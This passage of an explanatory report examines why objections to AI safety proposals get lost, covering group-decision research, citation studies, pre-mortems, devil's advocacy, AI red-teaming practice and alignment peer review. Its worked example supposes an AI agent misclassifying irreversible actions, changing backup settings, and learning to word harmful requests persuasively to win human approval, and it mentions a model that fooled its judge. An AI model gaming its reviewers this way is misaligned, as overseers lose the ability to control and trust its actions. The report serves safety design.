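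Objections received the most attention when a proposal's inventors looked for flaws themselves, as Armstrong and the debate team did. Both had also written down a formula or a set of rules precise enough to refute. But these inventors were researchers writing for a small expert audience, whereas Musk and Hinton were talking to the public, so five cases can't show which of these differences mattered. Studies of groups and of scientific publishing have much larger samples, though they observed activities other than discussing AI safety proposals.

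### Groups talk about what everyone already knows

A group ought to decide better than its members alone, because each member knows something the others don't. Stasser and Titus (1985) tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* by asking students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. The students read about the candidates separately, then met in groups of four to agree on one.

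Candidate A had the most good points. Some groups received all the facts. In others, the experimenters divided the facts so that A looked worse than B to most members:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Good points in total | 8 | 4 |
| Good points each member read | 2 | 4 |
| Bad points in total | 4 | 4 |
| Bad points each member read | 4 | 1 |

Each of the four members read a different two of A's eight good points, so together they had all of them. The experimenters warned everyone that the others might have different information. Of the 18 groups in which every member had all the facts, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided facts. In the groups whose facts are shown in the table, discussion raised the share of members who preferred B from 61 to 75 per cent.

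Part of the explanation is chance. Suppose each of the four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, while a fact that only one knows will come up 30 per cent of the time. Stasser and Titus argued that people also prefer to mention facts that support the candidate they already like.

In some of the groups with divided facts, the experimenters set members at odds over B and the third candidate, hoping that disagreement would bring out the good points about A, but this didn't help. Seven groups with divided facts chose A, and in each of them at least two of the four members had favoured A from the start, so a lone supporter of A never won over the other three.

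Researchers call this kind of task a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with divided information than with shared information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same analysis also found a strong correlation of 0.56 between how much of the members' unique information a group pooled and how good its decision was (0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one).

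Nicholson and colleagues describe an estimate that almost half of all groups would still fail to find the best option if their members shared every fact, because people give more weight to facts that suit their first preference. They also describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40 per cent of groups found the best option when they discussed the facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7 per cent when they stated their preferences first. On LessWrong, readers see a post's score before they read the comments.

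Money doesn't seem to fix this. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, and their groups still found the best one less often than they would have by guessing. People's beliefs about the task matter more. In *Discovery of hidden profiles by decision making groups*, students discussed a murder mystery in which different members had the critical clues. When they believed the evidence was sufficient to identify the culprit, 67 per cent of groups did so, compared with 35 per cent when they believed it was insufficient. A breaker in the ELK game is in a similar position to the groups that believed the evidence was sufficient, because the rules are based on the assumption that there is a flaw to find.

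The debate case fits this research best. Irving and a few others knew about obfuscated arguments and had a private document describing them, while everyone else had only the published paper to discuss. The tool AI case fits a different part of the research. Karnofsky had heard the institute's objection repeatedly, but it made no sense to him, so the difficulty was how he weighed it or how the institute explained it. The ELK contest doesn't fit, since ARC gave every entrant the same list of counterexamples.

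The experiments also differ from the cases in how the information is distributed. No student in a hidden profile has enough facts to see that A is best, so the group has to combine what its members know. With an AI safety proposal, one person usually knows the whole objection, which should make it easier to pass on.

### Copying the people who spoke first

People can also reach the wrong conclusion by reasoning sensibly about what others think. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to copy the people before them, whatever their own information suggests. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how easily this happens when people can see one another's choices but not the reasons for them.

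Suppose half of all proposals are flawed, and a researcher who reads one alone judges it correctly 70 per cent of the time. Researchers announce their verdicts one after another. If the proposal is flawed, then

chance that the first two both endorse it = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

The third researcher reads the proposal and thinks it is flawed. All three judgements are equally reliable, so her doubt cancels one of the two endorsements. The other still makes the odds 7 to 3 that the proposal is sound, so her best choice is to endorse it. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have endorsed it whatever she thought, learns nothing from her endorsement, and faces the same calculation, as does everyone after that. A hundred endorsements then contain no more information than the first two.

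If the first two researchers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two start afresh. In the long run, the group endorses about 16 per cent of flawed proposals (0.09 divided by 0.09 + 0.49). That is better than the 30 per cent a researcher judging alone would endorse, but copying wastes most of what the members know. If 21 researchers voted secretly, the majority would be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time.

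These figures assume that anyone with evenly balanced evidence follows their own judgement. Bikhchandani and colleagues instead assume that such people toss a coin, which raises the 9 per cent to 19.5 per cent and the 16 per cent to about 25 per cent.

A cascade is also fragile because it rests on little evidence, so one new piece of public evidence can overturn it. If people can see each other's private evidence as well as their verdicts, a long enough run of contrary evidence will change the group's mind. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews thirty years of later work and includes the complete blockage of learning among the possible outcomes.

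The theory applies most directly to conversation and votes. A newcomer who hears that two respected researchers like an idea, but not why, is in the third researcher's position. Written comments are different because they usually give reasons. The LessWrong users who criticised Bengio's post linked to Gwern's essay, so anyone could check the argument.

None of the five cases includes a record of who endorsed a proposal in what order, so they can't confirm that a cascade took place. Two fit the theory badly. The ELK entrants worked mostly on their own and sent their ideas to judges, so they had no earlier verdicts to copy. The person who nearly left an objection to Scientist AI in an application form assumed that somebody else had already raised it, and neither doubted the objection nor followed anybody's endorsement.

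Cascades can also lead people to reject good ideas, even in formal review. Bikhchandani and colleagues use their own paper as an example. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected it should lean towards rejection, and a third referee who knows of two rejections should lean further.

### Rebuttals that few people cite

In academic journals, critics can publish a formal rebuttal, and the authors often publish a reply next to it. If informality were the main reason objections get lost, journal rebuttals should get lost much less often.

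In 2011 Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington studied seven well-known fisheries papers that other scientists had rebutted. The seven papers had been cited 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011). On average, the originals received 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals. All seven had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so they were hardly typical. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) called the analysis interesting but small.

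Citation counts can also be misleading. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, examined 664 papers that cited a 2006 study of ocean life. The study was notorious for projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048, but only 11 per cent of the citing papers mentioned the projection. Most of the others could use the study without relying on the disputed projection.

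*The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) used a far larger sample of more than 3,000 critical letters in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the main American physics journals. It matched criticised papers with uncriticised ones from the same journal and field, with similar publication dates and citation counts, and compared their citation growth over the next three years. It found no significant difference in four of the five groups of journals. In the fifth, a set of specialist physics journals, criticised papers received slightly more citations.

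The most likely reason is that few people saw the letters. Only about 10 per cent of papers citing a criticised article in the general journals also cited the letter, compared with about 15 per cent in the physics journals. Both shares fell over time. Researchers working on similar topics were more likely to cite the letter, while those in more distant fields often seemed to have missed it. Chen and colleagues could not observe who had read a letter, so some researchers may have read one and decided it was wrong or irrelevant. Not all the letters were real criticism, though 65 per cent were in a hand-checked sample from *PNAS*.

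The pattern is similar in economics. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) followed replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Other economists barely cited these comments, and citations of the original papers did not fall even when a comment had found substantial problems. In medicine, critics told journals in 2019 about data irregularities and other concerns in 172 papers reporting clinical trials. According to The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers*, the trials had together collected more than 10,000 citations, and when editors acted, their notices appeared an average of five years after the paper.

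### How a claim grows without new evidence

Citations can also spread a claim without spreading the evidence against it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one claim through 242 papers. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a rare muscle disease.

Ten of the papers reported experiments that tested the claim directly. Four supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these experiments. Other authors didn't mention the contrary results, and no paper tried to refute them.

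Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached 21. Most of the growth came from papers that had no data on the question. Greenberg also counted chains of citation, in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third. Of more than 220,000 chains supporting the claim, 95 per cent passed through four review articles by the same research group. Some papers cited hypotheses as facts. One paper said that the protein deposits "may represent" an early change, and a later paper cited it as showing that they came first.

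Two of the six unwelcome papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. The laboratory never cited the data in one of these two papers, although it cited other experiments on the claim 104 times.

Greenberg chose one claim in one small field, so the study can't show how common this is. But it counts against relying on authors to publicise their own contrary evidence. The debate team did publicise theirs, perhaps because the flaw was an interesting result, whereas contrary data about a disease are merely awkward for a laboratory that has built its work on the claim.

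Among the five cases, the closest parallels to the research on groups are small: the recent papers on debate and ELK that left out a known objection, and the press articles that repeated Hinton's proposal without Li's reply.

### Whether it helps to hear everything at once

Connecting everyone may not be the best remedy when objections get lost between groups. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models of scientists who choose between two methods, share their results with their neighbours, and switch to whichever method looks better. In his models, a community where everyone hears everything learns faster than one with fewer connections, but is more likely to settle on the worse method.

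For example, an old treatment might be known to cure half of patients, while a new one cures 60 per cent, though nobody knows this yet. If a doctor tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is a 17 per cent chance that it will cure fewer than half of them and so look worse than the old one. If every doctor hears about such a poor result and nothing else, they may all drop the new treatment, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. If only a few doctors hear about it, the rest will carry on testing.

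The effect is much weaker when the evidence is good. With 100 patients instead of ten, the chance of such a misleading result falls below 2 per cent. In a 2017 reply, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that fewer connections help only when learning is difficult, for instance when there are few scientists, samples are small, or the two methods are almost equally good. For easier problems, a fully connected community does just as well and reaches a conclusion sooner.

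Making AI safe is a hard problem, so Zollman's warning might apply. The ELK contest gives it some support, since so many entrants converged after reading the same report. If some of them had not read it, they might have tried something else, but they might also have repeated ideas that it had already refuted.

The Tool AI case suggests the opposite. Karnofsky, the institute and later Bengio worked in fairly separate circles, which kept the idea alive but left its supporters without a usable version of the main objection. In Zollman's models, scientists always take into account the results they receive, so an objection can't get lost once it arrives. They also keep getting new results from experiments. But nobody can yet test whether a superhuman AI would accept being shut down, so new data won't reveal an argument that someone has missed.

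### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Ahmed and colleagues described how one safety community sustains itself. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety researchers are from those who study AI's present harms. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, out of about 102,000 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers with whom.

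Within that network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one field. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 per cent of pairs consisting of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same people.

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, which they present as a sign that the connection is fragile. But shuffling the field labels only lowered the figure to 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing papers with a great many others, and would be there even if the two fields were perfectly mixed.

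The two fields also overlap more than the headline suggests. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 per cent had work that used the vocabulary of both fields. The study measured collaboration, not citations, so it can't show that either side is unaware of the other's objections. Two people can read each other's work for years without writing a paper together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They warn that when the fields work separately, one may "rediscover" concepts that the other already has, without citing it, but they did not count how often this happens. They left out blog posts, which usually lack the data needed for such an analysis, and Roytburg and Miller left out blogs and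 preprints. Neither study therefore covers the places where most of the five proposals first circulated.

A division between research fields doesn't explain the off-switch and debate cases, because researchers inside the safety community found the main flaws. It fits Hinton's maternal instincts proposal somewhat better. Li's objection concerned who holds power, a question that ethics researchers often ask but that mostly didn't come up in the forum debates about tool AI and ELK. But Li raised it at the same conference where Hinton spoke, so the division can't explain why Hinton is not known to have answered.

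### When it is reasonable not to answer

Some objections deserve to be ignored. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can refute every proposal in advance, and nobody can answer every objection either. Suppose a proposal attracts 40 objections, four of them sound. If each takes two days to answer properly, answering all 40 would take 80 days.

The proposer might instead skim each one and answer only those that look sound. If such quick judgements are right 70 per cent of the time, the proposer will pick out about three of the four sound objections and eleven of the 36 unsound ones. Answering those takes four weeks instead of eleven. This is a sensible way to work, but it will usually leave at least one sound objection unanswered. (The numbers are invented, and a famous proposer may face thousands of objections.)

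Experts also disagree about which objections are sound. Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed the economists who wrote the comments and the authors they criticised, and the two sides often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. Hinton could fairly leave Thagard's point about the chemistry of maternal care unanswered, since it has little bearing on safety.

Counts of missing replies and missing citations, such as those in the rebuttal studies, include objections that someone considered and rejected without saying so. They therefore overstate how many good objections get lost.

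### The flaws nobody wrote down

Another bias works in the opposite direction. All five cases concern flaws that somebody eventually wrote down. The table omits flaws that nobody noticed and those that people only mentioned in conversation. Critics therefore appear to find flaws faster than they do, because the flaws that take longest to find are still missing from the table.

The choice of cases makes this worse, because they involve a Nobel laureate, some of the world's best-known AI researchers and one of its richest people. Chen and colleagues found that critical letters are disproportionately about papers that are already heavily cited. The criticised papers in *PNAS* had on average more citations than 68 per cent of comparable papers in the journal. If AI safety works the same way, a plan that a small company adopts after an internal discussion will receive much less criticism than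 a remark by Musk, even though the company might carry out the plan.

Stasser and Titus could measure how much their groups missed because they had hidden the facts themselves. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an AI safety proposal, but software inspectors have a way to estimate how many faults they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with ten in common. The second team caught half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. This works only if the teams search independently. Two critics who learned the subject on the same forum will tend to find the same faults, and the estimate of what they missed will be too low.

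## Pre-mortems, devil's advocates and red teams: what the trials show

An organisation can assign people to find fault with its plans instead of waiting for critics. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group prefers. A red team plays the enemy and tries to make the plan fail. All three methods let people criticise a plan without seeming disloyal, because they have been told to.

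Psychologists have tested pre-mortems and devil's advocates in a fair number of experiments. In most of these, they counted ideas or measured confidence, which is easier than testing whether plans turn out better.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
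3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others adds a different one, until the list is complete.
5. The manager goes through the list later, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In an ordinary review, the leader asks what might go wrong, and a loyal colleague can answer "not much". That answer doesn't work in a pre-mortem, where the leader tells everyone to assume the project has failed and asks why. People also write down their reasons alone, so they commit to a view before hearing anyone else's, which should make it harder for a cascade to start.

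Klein describes a project to give military planners new software for air campaigns. A team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said in the pre-mortem that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on the laptops used in the field, so it would take hours to run. The developers had a much faster shortcut, but had been reluctant to mention it. At another organisation, a senior executive noticed that the team would have too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had brought up the deadline in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

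In both stories, somebody in the room already knew the crucial fact, and the exercise got them to say it. That would have been useful in the debate case, where several people knew about obfuscated arguments long before the public did. Finding a flaw that nobody in the room knows about is harder, and these stories provide no evidence that a pre-mortem helps with it. Klein was also recommending the method, so he had no reason to include sessions that found nothing.

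### Where the 30 per cent comes from

Klein's article cites one study, and people who recommend pre-mortems have repeated its result ever since. Klein writes that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people who imagine that an event has already happened are 30 per cent better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

In an experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the experiment did not measure whether people identified reasons "correctly".

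The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to hold a pre-mortem. Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons a project might fail, three of which are real dangers. With 30 per cent more reasons, it lists 13. If the new reasons are as good as the old ones, the team will on average find about one more real danger. If the new reasons are just padding, the team finds no more real dangers and the manager has a longer list to read.

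### Lower confidence and longer lists

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu pandemic, each using one of five methods. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did, or listing cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

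Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who read a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or in a group made no significant difference, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

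Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. In these experiments, a pre-mortem that made a team doubt a bad plan would look the same as one that made it doubt a good plan.

The best evidence that pre-mortems find the right problems comes from a 2016 trial by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes. The researchers gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a proximity fuse. Some teams used a pre-mortem and others ordinary brainstorming. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks, so the researchers could check which teams found them.

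A panel scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, suggested better changes, and were better at spotting risks the original planners had missed. These results are much more persuasive than a longer list of risks would be. But with four to six people per team, the trial had at most 25 teams, all working on the same torpedo.

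*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot, carried out with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, in which 2,345 people made predictions about basketball playoffs, fantasy football, their own health goals or their skill at anagrams. Imagining failure reduced overconfidence, but it also led people to blame more of the imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather. It did not make them more likely to take action to improve their results.

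These people were mostly thinking about their own performance, so the effect may be weaker in a team criticising a design. Still, an AI safety team could easily fill a list with reasons like "a competitor released its model first" or "the regulator was too slow". Those are reasons why nobody carried out the proposal properly, and they leave open whether it would have worked if somebody had.

Even when people find the right problem, they may not act on it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in all, that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines. Yet few teams scaled their plans back, even though they had raised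 the objection themselves.

Practitioners are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. EFCOG credited the method with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks. Because the reviewers were in the same line of work as the teams, the review is better evidence that practitioners found the method worth keeping than that the method prevented failures.

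Governments have another problem with pre-mortems, because a list of reasons why a strategy will fail is embarrassing if it leaks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, also warn that participants may use the exercise to water a plan down. They therefore held their own pre-mortems "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". The secrecy probably made people more candid, but anyone who later takes up the same strategy has no list to work from. An AI safety researcher could publish the list as an appendix to the proposal, but colleagues might then leave out the most embarrassing items.

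### Asking someone to disagree

The devil's advocate began as an official of the Catholic Church. From 1587 he argued against each proposed saint, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional role in 1983, but by then companies had adopted the idea for meetings.

A 1990 meta-analysis by the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's advice alone. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a later experiment, found that the technique also helped teams whose members each held different facts. A devil's advocate is therefore probably better than no critic.

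Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether pretending to disagree works as well as really disagreeing. She describes the experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much to award in a personal injury case. Everyone initially favoured a low award, under $150,000. Each participant received messages that appeared to come from the others but that the experimenters had prepared in advance.

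In some groups, one of the people said to have written the messages argued for a high award. Participants either believed that this was the person's real opinion or knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more defences of the view they already held, roughly the opposite of what the technique is meant to achieve.

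Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to make the imitation as realistic as possible. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice of the experimenters typing objections from a script. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing, so she differed from a sincere dissenter only in having been asked to argue it. The sincere dissenter led people to think of more solutions, and more creative ones, but the devil's advocate made no significant difference, whether her real opinion was hidden, matched her role or contradicted it.

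Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) supports her finding with a different set-up. It put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, some of which agreed from the start while others really were divided. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option.

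None of this contradicts Schwenk, since devil's advocacy can be better than nothing and still worse than genuine dissent. But Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of people's ideas, not whether people discovered that a plan was wrong, which matters more for a safety proposal.

The debate case also suggests that critics don't always need to believe what they argue. Barnes was playing a part when she argued for the wrong answer about water squirting from pipes, yet her argument exposed a serious flaw in debate. Sincerity probably matters more when a critic has only a general worry and needs the group to take it seriously.

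The easiest way to get a sincere critic is to invite someone who already disagrees. When the Catholic Church was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Plenty of people in AI safety already disagree with any given proposal, and many of them have said so on LessWrong. ARC came close to doing this when it supported Matolcsi in publishing his objections to its plans.

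If no real critic is available, a long written case against the decision may be the next best thing. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes a firm that, after deciding to buy a stock, requires someone to spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about them. She compares this to a clone of authentic dissent. That is her impression of one firm, but several days of work should at least turn up more objections than ten minutes of playing devil's advocate.

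### Testing the model or testing the plan

The US military was using "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for people who imitate attackers. In AI, a red team is usually a group of people, or other AI systems, that try to make a model produce something harmful.

That tests a model rather than a proposal. A red team testing a smoke alarm might blow smoke at it from every direction and find that it always goes off. The team would not discover that tenants take the batteries out after burning toast unless somebody had asked it to attack the landlord's whole fire safety plan. The debaters paid to lie in OpenAI's physics debates and the breaker in the ELK game did attack proposals, before there was any finished system to test.

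Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined what AI companies and others were calling red-teaming. The US president's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition leaves open who should do the testing, which dangers to look for, and what to do with the results.

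Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises, five on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and one at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Some used hand-picked experts with plenty of time, others used crowds with a time limit, and others used language models to attack themselves. The goals ranged from specific national security threats to anything "harmful". Even with a vague goal, which is supposed to encourage variety, some people with limited time kept attacking the same weak point because it was easy, so harder problems could go untested.

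Outsiders often couldn't learn much from the results either. Only three of the six exercises made specific examples public. One released all 38,961 recorded attacks, while the other two released only a selection. Some of the secrecy was reasonable, since a public list of working attacks helps attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing what the testers missed.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a show of safety that reassures people without protecting them much. They did not reject red-teaming itself, and acknowledged that companies may do effective work in private. They proposed questions to settle before, during and after an exercise. The most useful for a safety proposal may be who is in charge of fixing the problems, because the game developers had shown that a list of problems can achieve little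 by itself.

Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but red-teaming has spread. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes it as an established part of how companies evaluate AI, supported by ready-made datasets of attacks. Its definition is still disputed. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds that AI red-teaming lacks "a coherent theoretical foundation", though practitioners generally try to cover every kind of harm a system could cause. The paper recommends large exercises open to the public, which would bring in people a company might not think to hire.

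*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the product around it and the people who use it. For example, a company can make its model much harder to trick and still connect it to a payment system that nobody checks.

The clearest progress has been on measurement. Companies often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer, but the number depends heavily on how they count. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. A team that tries every harmful request once will report a rate of 10 per cent. A team that makes ten independent attempts at each request, and counts it as a success if any of them works, will report

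1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

for the same model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) proposes that testers first state what they want to estimate and what kind of attacker they have in mind, and then design the exercise to estimate it. This makes results easier to compare, but it can't help with a kind of attacker that nobody thought of.

### A pre-mortem on a simple proposal

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its files, payments and customer emails, and somebody proposes a safety rule: the AI must ask a person before any irreversible action. The AI makes 400 requests a day. One in 1,000 would do serious harm, and the person who reviews them misses 20 per cent of the harmful ones. The number of harmful actions the reviewer approves in a year is

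400 × 365 × 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 29

The rule prevents four out of five disasters, cutting them from 146 a year to 29. But most people who hear that a human approves every irreversible action will not expect 29 a year.

The manager calls six colleagues together, tells them that it is a year later and the rule has failed badly, and asks them to write down why. Besides the reviewer's ordinary mistakes, they come up with these reasons:

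| Why the rule failed | What the team changes |
|---|---|
| With 72 seconds per request in an eight-hour day, and harmless requests nearly every time, the reviewer stopped reading them. | Cut the number of requests, and add fake harmful ones to check that the reviewer is paying attention. |
| The AI thought it could correct a mistaken email later, so it classed sending one as reversible and never asked. | Engineers decide which actions need approval, and separate software blocks those actions until a person agrees. |
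| The AI shortened the time for which the company keeps backups, a setting anyone can change back. The old backups expired that night. | Changes to backups, permissions and the approval system itself need approval too. |
| The AI asked to "remove duplicate records", and 3,000 of them weren't duplicates. | The reviewer sees the affected records as well as the AI's description. |
| Thieves emptied an account while the AI's request to close it waited until morning. | The AI may freeze an account without asking, because a person can unfreeze it. |

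To cut the number of requests, the team makes more actions reversible. Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, and most payments wait a day before they go out. As a result, 300 of the 400 daily requests are no longer needed. Two people now separately review each of the remaining 100, with almost five minutes for each.

If harmful requests are as common as before, the two reviewers will see about 36 a year. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss 4 per cent of those, or between one and two a year. If they always make the same mistakes, they will miss about seven.

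Nobody now reviews the other 300 actions a day in advance, and about 110 of them a year are harmful. If people notice 90 per cent of the harmful ones in time to undo them, 11 will do lasting harm, and the total falls from 29 under the original rule to about 12. If people notice only 70 per cent, the total rises to about 34. Before relying on the delays, the team should therefore measure how often people notice a mistaken deletion or payment in time.

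This proposal is much better than the original, and it took six people an hour or two. They would probably still miss one flaw. A year later, the company that makes the AI wants to train a new version, and the approval records look like ideal training data, with thousands of requests marked "approved" or "refused". Training rewards the AI for approved requests, so it learns to write requests that people approve, either by proposing better actions or by describing bad ones more persuasively.

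Suppose each reviewer now independently misses 60 per cent of the AI's harmful requests. Both will miss 36 per cent, so they will approve about 13 a year instead of one or two. The fake requests won't reveal the change, because employees write them and each reviewer still catches 80 per cent of them.

The original rule doesn't mention training, and the people who make the mistake aren't at the meeting. The six colleagues know about backups, payments and tired reviewers, so they write those down. Somebody who had read about ELK, or about the Gemini model that learned to fool its judge, might think of the mistake within minutes. A repaired rule would ban training the AI to win approval and require later checks on what its approved actions did.

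## Journals, paid reviewers and AI reviewers for safety research

A pre-mortem draws only on what its participants know. Peer review adds an outside reviewer, and an editor can refuse to publish until the author has answered the reviewer. Safety researchers have argued for years about whether they need peer review, and since October 2026 they have had their own journal in which to try it.

### What forums do well and what they miss

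The founders of the Alignment Forum expected open comments to be faster and more thorough than peer review. They were right about speed. Forums also keep critical comments visible to every later reader of a post. If a journal's referee finds a fatal flaw, the editor rejects the paper and usually only the author learns why. The author may then send it to another journal, whose referee hasn't seen the first review.

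*The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a forum post from early 2021, complained that researchers who publish only on the Alignment Forum or a preprint server find it very hard to get deep feedback. Five years later, the Alignment Journal makes the same complaint, saying that a few works attract deep scrutiny while anything short of the most popular often gets no expert review.

Neither gives figures. Alignment Forum posts average four to five comments each, but many could still get little or no response. If 10 of every 100 posts drew 40 comments each and the other 90 drew 45 in total, the average would still be about 4.5.

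Peer review can be shallow too. A commenter under the 2021 post who had published a few physics papers said the only useful thing a referee had ever pointed out was a typo in an equation. The referees' other comments were about whether the work deserved to be published. The commenter allowed that physics might simply be doing peer review badly.

### Three earlier attempts

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review some of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's recent papers, to help it decide how much to give the institute. It published the reviews without the reviewers' names. It concluded that the institute had made limited progress, roughly what a bright graduate student might manage unsupervised in one to three years. It also thought the research had less potential to reduce risk than other work it could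 fund. The institute disagreed with this assessment, and Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave the institute $3.75 million, partly because a single well-regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of its paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The reviews put objections in writing, and the people concerned answered them. But the reviews were meant to inform a funding decision, so they ended when it was made. The second grant also shows how much can depend on who does the reviewing.

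In 2021 Adam Shimi and two other volunteers tried to give in-depth feedback on Alignment Forum posts. They asked which posts deserved a proper review, read them closely as a group, and published long assessments of a few, including posts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Abram Demski. The series soon stopped, most likely because several people had to study and discuss each post without pay.

LessWrong's annual review has lasted much longer. Every December since 2019, users have nominated posts that are at least a year old, written reviews of them and voted on which are worth keeping. The delay lets readers see how an idea has held up, and some authors come back to criticise their own posts. The review probably survives because the site's staff organise it and voting takes readers little time. However, somebody has to remember a post to nominate it, so a post that nobody examined when it was published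 is unlikely to be reviewed later.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

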